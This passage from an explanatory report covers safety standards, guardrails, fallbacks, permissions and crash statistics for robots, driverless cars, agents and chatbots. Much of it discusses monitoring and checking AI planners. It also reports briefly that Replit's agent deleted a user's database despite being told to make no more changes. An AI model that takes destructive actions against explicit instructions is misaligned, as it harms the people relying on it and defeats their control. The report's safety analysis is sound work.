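These calculations come from standards for industrial workplaces, not care homes. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to ISO (2025), its first part does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access, and it gives service robots and consumer products as examples of what it excludes. The calculations are still useful in a care home, but following them doesn't make a robot compliant.

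ISO 13482, published in 2014, is closer to the care home's needs because it covers personal care robots, including ones that fetch and carry. It predates robots controlled by vision-language-action models, so an operator can't treat a certificate as proof that the planner makes safe choices.

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 properly covers a humanoid in a factory. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 leaves out industrial sites, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, which normally has to pass a wider enquiry and a vote before publication.

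Even the finished standard will not cover every humanoid. The draft scope published by ISO covers only workplaces where the public is barred or has restricted access, and it leaves out robots that a person steers the whole time. It would not cover a show where children stand beside a dancing robot. When a vendor claims that a robot "meets ISO safety standards", an operator should ask which standard, and whether it covers the place where the robot will run.

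### Narrowing the operating conditions

A robot that runs in fewer situations will meet fewer surprises. The care home could keep its robot on the ground floor, run it only between nine and eleven in the morning, and have it carry only cold drinks. The last rule prevents scalds without any improvement to the camera or the planner.

Some conditions are easier to enforce than others. A clock can end the robot's shift, and a closed door can keep it on one floor. A condition like "only when no children are visiting" is much harder to enforce because something has to detect a child. Detection can fail, as it did when the flood alerts Waymo used in Atlanta came too late. When the robot can't detect a condition dependably, the operator should choose a stricter one it can detect, such as turning the robot off throughout visiting hours.

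A system limited to narrow conditions leaves part of the job for people to do. If a third of the residents' requests for drinks come outside the robot's two hours, staff still have to carry those drinks, and the home may save less than the robot costs. Mercedes-Benz had the same problem with Drive Pilot, which offered drivers too little within its limits.

### Checking each action with something simpler

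If people have to be nearby and the conditions can't be narrowed further, a separate component can check each action before it takes effect. The simplest of these components do a single job. A light curtain, for example, projects a row of beams across an opening and stops the machine when anything interrupts them.

Engineers can calculate how often an emergency-stop system will fail, because it has few parts and they know each part's failure rate. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens system with 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI planner. The Siemens figure measures only how dependably the stop works, not whether stopping is the right response.

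More capable checks can monitor movements that have no fixed boundary. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys these checks and divides them into fast and slow. A fast check runs about 100 times a second. It compares each movement the model generates with a set of allowed movements and replaces any movement outside the set with the closest allowed one. This can keep an arm from hitting a wall or a person, but the check can't distinguish a knife from a spoon.

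A slow check uses another AI model to judge the context, such as whether the robot is handing a knife to a child. It runs about once a second, so an arm moving at 1 metre per second can travel a metre between checks. A robot near people therefore needs a fast check for collisions as well as a slow one for bad plans.

Both kinds also block some harmless actions. If a check wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions and the robot attempts 500 a day, it interrupts the robot ten times a day, and staff will be tempted to switch the check off. Repeated corrections can also push the robot into positions that were not in its training data, where it does worse at the task.

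### Guardrails or a safer model

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on separate checks and how much on training the model itself to avoid danger.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for separate checks, or guardrails. It proposes a "decision gate", which can reject a plan before the robot starts, and an "action gate", which can change any movement command before it reaches the motors. Its best argument is that training can make mistakes rarer but can't stop the ones that remain. If the model's output goes straight to the motors, a single bad output becomes a movement. Catastrophes are also rare in training data, so the model has been trained least on the most dangerous situations.

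Kim and colleagues support this with examples and other people's research, not an experiment of their own. Some of the evidence in Li and colleagues' survey also supports it. On the SafeAgentBench benchmark, the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of plainly hazardous tasks. Those agents used older models, and newer ones may refuse more, but 10% is far too low for a robot's safety to depend on the model's refusals alone.

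The case for training is that a check can block only what it can detect. Tea is harmless to one resident but could choke another, and no rule about speed or distance accounts for that difference. The robot needs a model that can take the situation into account, and training can improve this ability with few examples, as Jindal and colleagues found using 200.

Their method explains some of this success. Each training example included written reasoning that listed the objects in a picture, marked each one as allowed or forbidden under the robot's limits, and then gave an answer. In a second stage, the researchers penalised the model whenever it pointed to a forbidden object. The model's reasoning became about half as long, which matters for a robot that has to act quickly, and it pointed to objects about as accurately as before.

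However, the researchers generated the training examples in the same way as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen. The test also involved pointing at pictures rather than moving an arm. Jindal and colleagues write that AI systems do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical machinery, and they do not claim that training makes separate checks unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a guardrail that is itself an AI model may have been trained on data similar to the planner's and may miss the same dangers. Suppose one in 100 of the planner's plans is dangerous. A guardrail that catches 90% of the dangerous plans lets through one in every 1,000 plans. If it misses most of the dangers the planner misses and catches only 30%, it lets through seven in 1,000.

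The argument for separate checks is strongest when a simple rule can describe the danger, such as too much speed, force or spending. When the danger depends on context, the guardrail needs much the same judgement as the planner, so a second model may miss the same dangers and add less protection than the operator expects. The operator can measure this by collecting 100 dangerous plans that its own planner produced and counting how many the guardrail blocks. Testing the guardrail on a standard list of dangerous requests would not reveal a blind spot it shares with the planner.

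### When stopping is dangerous

A check that blocks an action can leave a robot stopped partway through a task. Kim and colleagues describe a robot that is carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks towards it. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make it freeze, holding the pan where the child can reach it. They suggest that the robot should instead slow down, keep 1 metre from the child rather than the usual 0.3, and put the pan down further away. They have not tested this, and it would work only if the robot could track the child. The example shows why the operator has to choose a fallback for each task, including what the robot should do with anything it is holding.

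When its power is cut, a factory arm brakes and stays where it is, but a walking humanoid falls over. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied this problem with a Unitree G1, the same type of robot that kicked the boy in Xinjiang. They put a light curtain across the open side of its work area and used the stop signal to make the robot stand still and keep its balance.

The robot can't always stop at once. If it has one foot in the air, it has to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly could topple it. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop after the signal arrived. The researchers put the longest total response at about 1.1 seconds, assuming a normal wireless delay. A person walks 1.76 metres in that time. If a message took the full 192 milliseconds that the system tolerates, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

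Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's connection 12 times, and it stayed upright every time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that fell on one stop in five would still have a 7% chance of passing all 12 trials. The stop also depends on Unitree's balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails. They therefore do not claim that the whole system meets a safety standard.

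The operator of a humanoid robot has to leave room for it to fall. A robot 1.3 metres tall can land on anyone within about 1.3 metres. The care home could avoid the problem by choosing a robot with a wide, heavy base on wheels, which stays upright without power but can't climb stairs.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had a fallback that made a crash worse. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its empty cars was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, beside a car with a human driver. When the light turned green, both moved off while a woman was still crossing the road. The human driver hit her, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, ran over her and stopped.

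If the car had stayed there, its response would have been defensible, since few drivers could have avoided someone thrown in front of them. But after a moment it started to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before it stopped again. Firefighters had to lift the car off her, and she survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over was the planned fallback, and it is often sensible after a minor collision because a stationary car can cause another crash. Cruise's car pulled over because its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. After a frontal impact, it would have stayed where it was. The software also failed to detect that someone was trapped underneath the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not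 have driven on without checking.

Cruise then handled the crash badly. It showed regulators a video the next day, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video, but connection problems had interrupted it at some meetings. It also found that the employees had not pointed out the dragging themselves.

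The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. It recalled the software in 950 cars in November, and its chief executive resigned that month. The company paid the woman a multi-million-dollar settlement (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*). It also paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

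In its recall, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary driving would rarely have revealed the fault. An operator has to test the fallback by feeding the system wrong information about what has just happened and checking that its response is still safe.

A better rule for city streets is that after hitting a person, or something it can't identify, the car stays still until someone has checked underneath. The drawback is that a car may block a lane for ten minutes after hitting a plastic bin. On a freeway, a stopped car could cause another crash, so the rule has to depend on where the car is.

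### Limits for software agents

An agent has no arm to slow down, but an operator can restrict what its account can do. The pharmacy's assistant could have four limits:

| Limit | At the pharmacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least permission | The assistant can open only the records of the patient who has logged in | It can't help a daughter who orders for her father until he authorises her |
| Approval for irreversible actions | A pharmacist confirms each cancellation | Cancellations wait until the pharmacist is at work |
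| Backups | The system saves a copy of all records every hour | The pharmacy pays for storage and has to practise restoring the copies |
| Spending limits | The assistant can order up to £200 of stock a day | It can't respond to a sudden shortage without help |

"Least permission" means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. The database has to enforce this, because an agent can ignore an instruction. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had told it to make no more changes. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete live data, the attempt would have produced an error message instead.

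Approval protects people only if the approver reads each request, so operators should require it only for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message, paying a stranger or disclosing a medical record. Suppose the assistant makes 400 changes a day, 40 of them cancellations, and the pharmacist needs a minute to review each change. Reviewing the cancellations would take her 40 minutes, but reviewing all the changes would take nearly seven hours, and she would soon start approving them without reading them.

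A delay can sometimes replace an approval. If a cancellation takes effect after 24 hours and the patient gets a text message straight away, she can reverse it herself. This works less well for people who don't read their messages, and it's no use for a medicine that somebody needs today.

The agent must not be able to change or delete the backups, or one mistake could destroy both the records and the copies. Even with hourly backups, a failure can erase up to an hour of work, and restoring the records can't replace a dose that a patient has already missed.

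A spending limit caps the damage even if nobody understands what went wrong:

**largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices**

With a limit of £200 a day and a check once a week, the pharmacy can lose at most £1,400. A limit on the number of actions works the same way. If the pharmacy never has more than about 50 cancellations a day, a cap of 60 would not affect normal work, but it would stop a faulty assistant from cancelling every prescription overnight.

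### Age limits and handover for chatbots

A chatbot can do harm through what it says, without any special permissions, so its limits depend more on who is using it and what happens when a conversation turns dangerous than on what it is permitted to do.

Asking for a date of birth stops very few children, because they can type a false one. Checking identity documents works better, but it means collecting sensitive information from everyone and shutting out adults who have no documents. Some companies instead estimate age from how people use the service, as OpenAI began doing in ChatGPT in January 2026. ChatGPT applies its teenage settings when the estimate is uncertain, and adults can remove them by proving their age.

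Age-estimation software misclassifies both children and adults. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them under 18, and its software recognises 90% of the children but wrongly classes 5% of the adults as children. It would miss 10,000 children and restrict 45,000 adults. A stricter setting would miss fewer children but restrict more adults. Because some children will still be classed as adults, the replies that adults get should be reasonably safe for a child.

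The operator also has to decide what to offer children instead. A ban on open-ended conversations, like Character.AI's, removes the most risk but also takes away whatever comfort children got from them. A restricted version keeps some of the benefit, but its safeguards have to work in long conversations, where they are weakest.

A stopping rule that ends the conversation when an adult is in crisis protects the company from having its system say something worse, but it may leave a suicidal person alone when she has just asked for help. When Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told the models not to do so if a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

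A safer fallback limits what the chatbot does but keeps it talking to the user. The chatbot stops discussing methods, ends any role-play, gives the number of a crisis line and offers to connect her to a person. It keeps replying until that person answers, because leaving her alone in a queue is little better than ending the conversation.

Handing conversations to a person requires staff at the hours when users are in trouble. If a service has 10,000 conversations a day and two in every 1,000 need a person for half an hour, that is 20 handovers and ten hours of work a day, much of it possibly at night. Some handovers will be false alarms, and some users will say less if they know a stranger may read their messages. A pharmacy with no staff at night should have its assistant give the number of an open crisis line and not promise that a pharmacist will call back.

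## How much evidence justifies removing the supervisor

Even with good limits, the operator has to show that the remaining harm is rare enough to accept. For rare injuries, a trial with supervisors present would have to run without injury for far longer than most operators could manage before it justified removing the supervisors.

### What a spotless trial proves

Suppose a care company runs 20 tea-carrying robots for 12 hours a day over 30 days, which comes to 7,200 hours, and nobody gets scalded. The robots may be safe, or the company may have been lucky. If scalds happen independently of each other at a steady rate of *r* per hour, then over *n* hours

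**chance of no scalds = e^(−r × n)**

At a rate of one scald per 7,200 hours, this chance is 37%, so robots that dangerous would often get through the month without an injury. By convention, statisticians reject only those rates that would give such a good result less than 5% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3, so

**95% upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ n**

For this trial, the bound is 3 ÷ 7,200, or one scald per 2,400 hours. The trial rules out only higher rates. At the bound itself, the same robots would scald three people a month. If one scald had happened during the trial, the bound would be 4.74 ÷ 7,200, or about one scald per 1,500 hours.

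To show that scalds happen less than once per 100,000 hours, the company needs 300,000 hours without one. Its fleet runs a combined 240 hours a day, so this takes 1,250 days, or nearly three and a half years. A single scald extends the trial to about five and a half years. The robots are also unlikely to pass unless they are much safer than the target. If their true rate were one scald per 100,000 hours, they would have a 5% chance of completing 300,000 hours without one. For an even chance, they would need a rate of about one per 433,000 hours.

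The calculation assumes that scalds are independent and that the software and conditions stay the same. Scalds may not be independent if the robots share software. A trial in June provides little evidence about the risk at Christmas, when more children visit.

A supervised trial also measures the robot and its supervisor together. If a nurse moved six cups before anyone touched them, the company can't count the hours of that trial as evidence that the robot is safe alone. It has to record each intervention and estimate what would have happened without it.

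### How far a driverless car would have to drive

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, its developer would need

**3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) = 275 million miles**

without a death, which matches the figure in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years.

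If some deaths occur, the developer needs more miles. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

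Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, calls Kalra and Paddock's claim untenable as stated and objects to treating safety as a simple estimate of a failure rate. In a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini argues that the claim holds if a developer's only evidence is how far the car has driven without an accident, and if the car and its use stay the same. The two positions are compatible, because developers usually have other evidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded only that test driving *alone* could not prove safety.

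Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a later RAND study that modelled the early release of cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that it prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This argument is good on roads, where the alternative is human drivers, who also kill people, but weaker in a care home, where nurses already carry tea and seldom scald anyone.

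### Other evidence

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so counting them gives an estimate of the injury rate sooner. Suppose the robots leave hot tea within a confused resident's reach 14 times in 7,200 hours. If one in 200 of those cups scalds somebody, the company can expect a scald about every 100,000 hours. A 30-day count of injuries could not have shown a rate that low. But if the true share is one cup in 50, the company can expect a scald about every 26,000 hours, and it has little evidence for either share. Some dangerous faults also produce no near misses that anyone notices.

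A scenario test creates a rare situation on purpose. If staff step into a robot's path 300 times and it stops every time, the formula gives a failure rate below 1% in that situation. The test might take two days, whereas residents might take a year to step out 300 times. But testers stage only the situations they think of, and staff who know the robot is coming do not move like residents with dementia.

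Simulation can cover far more hours. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, people had caused these crashes, often in ways that software would not. The method can't reveal mistakes that only software makes, such as pulling over with someone trapped under the car.

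A staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. The company might leave two robots unsupervised in one home, then ten, then all of them. But even after a stage with no injuries, the 95% bound allows for three injuries in a next stage of the same length, and 15 in one five times as long. Each expansion also brings new buildings and residents, so the earlier record may not apply.

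A safety case combines all this evidence in a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo lists the hazards, sets a standard for each and checks the evidence against those standards before it releases new software. The company writes that it uses crash statistics to check the safety case after release, and that they do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough".

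The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. Hsu and colleagues address this with three levels of evidence for AI agents. At the lowest level, the operator asserts that the agent stays within its limits. At the middle level, the operator tests this where the agent will run. At the highest level, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. Their proposal also requires a claim that a test can disprove. For example, if an operator claims that a person approves each action, logs showing that the person accepts everything by reflex would disprove it.

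The care company should likewise state in its safety case which findings would make it keep the supervisor. If it can't name any, its trial didn't test whether removing the supervisor is safe.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are the best-measured example of unsupervised AI near people, because American rules require crash reports and Waymo publishes its mileage. This table covers the 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 and gives the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles:

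| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo estimates that average drivers would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death than its cars did over the same distance, or about 58 compared with three. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound for Waymo is 7.75 over that distance, or 0.029 per million miles. That is about a seventh of the human rate, so chance does not explain the difference.

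Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury crash rate because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%.

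The result varies by city and type of crash. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The reduction was 96% for crashes between vehicles at junctions and 48% for rear-end crashes.

Kusano and colleagues published two peer-reviewed studies using these methods, the first covering 7.1 million miles and the second 56.7 million. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) reports that the second study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, but the company publishes the data behind its comparisons, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

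The insurer Swiss Re led a peer-reviewed study, in collaboration with Waymo, of insurance claims over 3.8 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. It found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. But that distance is too short to rule out, at 95% confidence, an injury claim rate as high as one per 1.3 million miles. A follow-up over 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the advantage.

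The precision of the comparison behind Waymo's injury results depends mainly on how many crashes its cars would normally have had. Americans' total mileage hardly affects it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, therefore made a poor objection to those results when it said, in a Verge article on Waymo's first 170 million miles, that Waymo has covered only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year.

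The objection is much stronger for deaths. Human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have had about three over Waymo's distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo acknowledges this and does not report deaths separately.

Another criticism is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so nobody inside can get hurt. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This reply is fairly convincing because the reduction in airbag crashes is almost the same as the reduction in injuries.

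Other gaps matter more to an operator. The mileage comes from only five of the areas where Waymo operates, none of which gets much snow. The comparison leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. Its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the finding that Waymo is safer than ordinary traffic doesn't establish that it is safer than a sober, attentive person.

### Tesla's record in Austin

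Tesla's record is much harder to judge. Its Austin robotaxis had 14 crashes between their launch in June 2025 and January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Two caused minor injuries. Fortune (2026) estimates that the fleet had driven about 800,000 paid miles by mid-January, or about one crash per 57,000 miles. *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, counts 17 crashes up to March 2026.

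A safety monitor was aboard in all 17 crashes. Every trip had a monitor until January 2026, when Tesla started offering rides without one, and the crash figures don't show how many trips had one after that. The record up to January therefore measures the car and the monitor together. Electrek points out that nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

Fortune reports that, by Tesla's own measure, human drivers are four times safer than its robotaxis. That comparison is unfair to Tesla if the human figure omits minor bumps, which robotaxi companies have to report and ordinary drivers usually don't. Injuries are a fairer measure. Tesla's robotaxis had two injury crashes in 800,000 miles, or 2.5 per million miles, while the human benchmark that Waymo uses for Austin is 3.25. But with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 9 per million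 miles. These figures are too uncertain to establish whether Tesla's cars, even with monitors aboard, were safer than human drivers.

Even if nobody was seriously hurt in Tesla's nearly 2 million unsupervised miles up to September 2026, the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious crashes would be 1.5 per million miles, about nine times the human benchmark for Austin. Tesla would need roughly 18 million unsupervised miles with nobody seriously hurt to bring that bound down to the human rate.

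Raw crash counts are even less useful for comparing companies. In autumn 2025, Electrek noted that federal records listed 1,267 crashes involving Waymo cars and only a handful involving Tesla's robotaxis, but Waymo had driven more than 200 times as far. Raw counts also include very light impacts. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

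Comparisons can also mix up crashes and crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

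Readers also need to know what happened in each crash. Tesla has the descriptions in its federal reports withheld as confidential, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro publish theirs, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Tesla also took five months to add to one report that a crash in July 2025 had put somebody in hospital, so anyone counting crashes in the meantime would have thought that one was harmless.

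### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing the road near her school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its peer-reviewed model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026).

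The NTSB has since confirmed the 17 mph figure in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), but the report gives no impact speed. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the automated car was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

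If the impact speed was 6 mph, braking made the collision less severe, because the car had only about an eighth of the energy it had at 17 mph. But the comparison with a human driver seems to assume that both were going the same speed before braking. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a queue of cars outside a school might already have been going slower.

A lower speed could have made a large difference. The distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds, so the distance in which it braked from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car travelling at √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. With the same braking from the same point, a car obeying the 15 mph limit would have stopped just before reaching her. This rough calculation from Waymo's figures shows why the crash can't be judged on reaction time alone, and NHTSA asks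 in its *ODI Resume* (2026) whether the car used appropriate caution near a school.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia did not stop properly for one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a defect in which its cars would sometimes stop, or start to stop, and then drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop sign.

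Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo announced the updates. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when pupils were arriving or leaving.

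Another violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote helper to say whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The helper, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The car had detected uncertainty and requested help, as designed, so an update that only changed how it behaves around buses would not have prevented the violation.

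In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had stopped the school bus safety violations. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which suggests that later changes helped. With none in about five months of school, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.6 a month, well below the five Austin reported for November 2025. Austin's buses carry cameras that film drivers who pass them, so a violation there would be hard to miss. But a citation requires someone to report the violation and an authority to act on it, and the citation count doesn't show how many stopped buses the cars encountered. To prove that the fix worked, Waymo would need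 to publish violations per bus encountered, before and after the update.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Because an update can change a system's behaviour, the strictest approach is to restart the count of hours after each one, but few operators could accept that. If the care company updates its robots every month, each version gets only 7,200 hours, too few to rule out any injury rate below one per 2,400 hours.

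Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, which gives it enough data to compare injury rates. But a good average can hide a recent decline in safety. If a fleet drove 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and a faulty update then doubled the rate for the next 10 million miles, the overall rate would rise only from 0.60 to 0.62.

Operators can avoid both extremes by deciding in advance which evidence each kind of change affects. Hsu and colleagues propose sorting changes into those that void a reliability claim, those that require some new tests and those that don't affect it. New wording on the care robot's screen would not affect the evidence about how often it spills tea. A new planner would void the evidence about where it puts the cup, but the tests of its speed limit would still count if an unchanged motor controller enforces the limit.

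After a major update, the company should bring supervisors back for a while and release the new version to a few robots first. It can then compare those robots' near misses with those of robots still running the old version in the same weeks. Comparing them with last year's near misses would mix the effect of the update with the effects of changes in the residents and staff.

### When to bring the supervisor back

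Before removing the supervisor, an operator should decide what would justify bringing the supervisor back, because after an accident the operator can easily find a reason to call it a one-off.

A single serious injury should be enough to restore supervision, or stop the system, until somebody has explained it. Minor events need a threshold because a few will happen by chance. Suppose the company's safety case predicts two near misses a month. If they occur independently, the chance of exactly *k* in a month is

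**e^(−2) × 2^k ÷ k!**

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Adding up these chances gives the middle column of the table. The last column does the same for a system that has become twice as dangerous.

| Near misses in a month | Chance if the rate is still 2 | Chance if it has doubled to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 56.7% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37.1% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21.5% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 11.1% |

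If the company restores supervision after six near misses in a month, it will do so needlessly in only 1.7% of months, or about once in five years. But if the rate of near misses doubles, it has only a 21.5% chance of detecting the change in any one month. A threshold of four would detect it much sooner but would also cause a false alarm about every seven months. The company could investigate at four near misses and bring the supervisors back at six.

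The company can also count near misses over a longer period. With six expected in three months, 12 or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If the rate had doubled, the company would count 12 or more over half the time.

The threshold has to change with the amount of use. If the company doubles its fleet, it should expect four near misses a month, and six would no longer be unusual. After a fix, the threshold should fall. If an update is supposed to cut a fault to one event in ten months, two events in the same month would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. By that standard, the five incidents Austin reported for November were strong evidence that the school-bus fix had not worked.

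These rules can also fail for practical reasons. Staff who know that a sixth report will bring back an unpopular rota may not file it, so somebody with no stake in the result should count the incidents. The company also needs to keep trained supervisors available, because if it has dismissed them all, its only safe response is to switch off the robots.

### Incident reports that the law requires

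The rules differ by product, and an operator may have to follow more than one.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order (US) | Crashes of automated vehicles | Five days for the most serious |
| Consumer Product Safety Act (US) | Defects in consumer products that could cause substantial harm | 24 hours |
| Workplace safety rules (US) | Workers' deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
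| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for widespread or critical-infrastructure incidents |
| General Product Safety Regulation (EU) | Accidents with consumer products that cause death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay |

Waymo filed its formal report on the Santa Monica collision on the fifth day. Under American workplace rules, a care home would have to report it if a robot put a nurse in hospital. Those rules would not cover Mrs Clarke, because she is not an employee, though other health and care regulations might.

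Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the duty to report to the authorities falls mainly on the company that developed the system. Operators have to tell that company immediately, so they need to know whom to call. They should check when this applies to them, because the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

Fewer reporting rules apply to chatbots. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but its definition focuses on catastrophic risks and would rarely cover a case where one user followed bad medical advice. From July 2027, California will also require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

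Most of these rules cover injuries or defects, and none requires a full count of near misses or the hours a system ran. The operator has to keep these records itself, because without them it can't calculate a rate, set a threshold or tell whether an update made the system worse.
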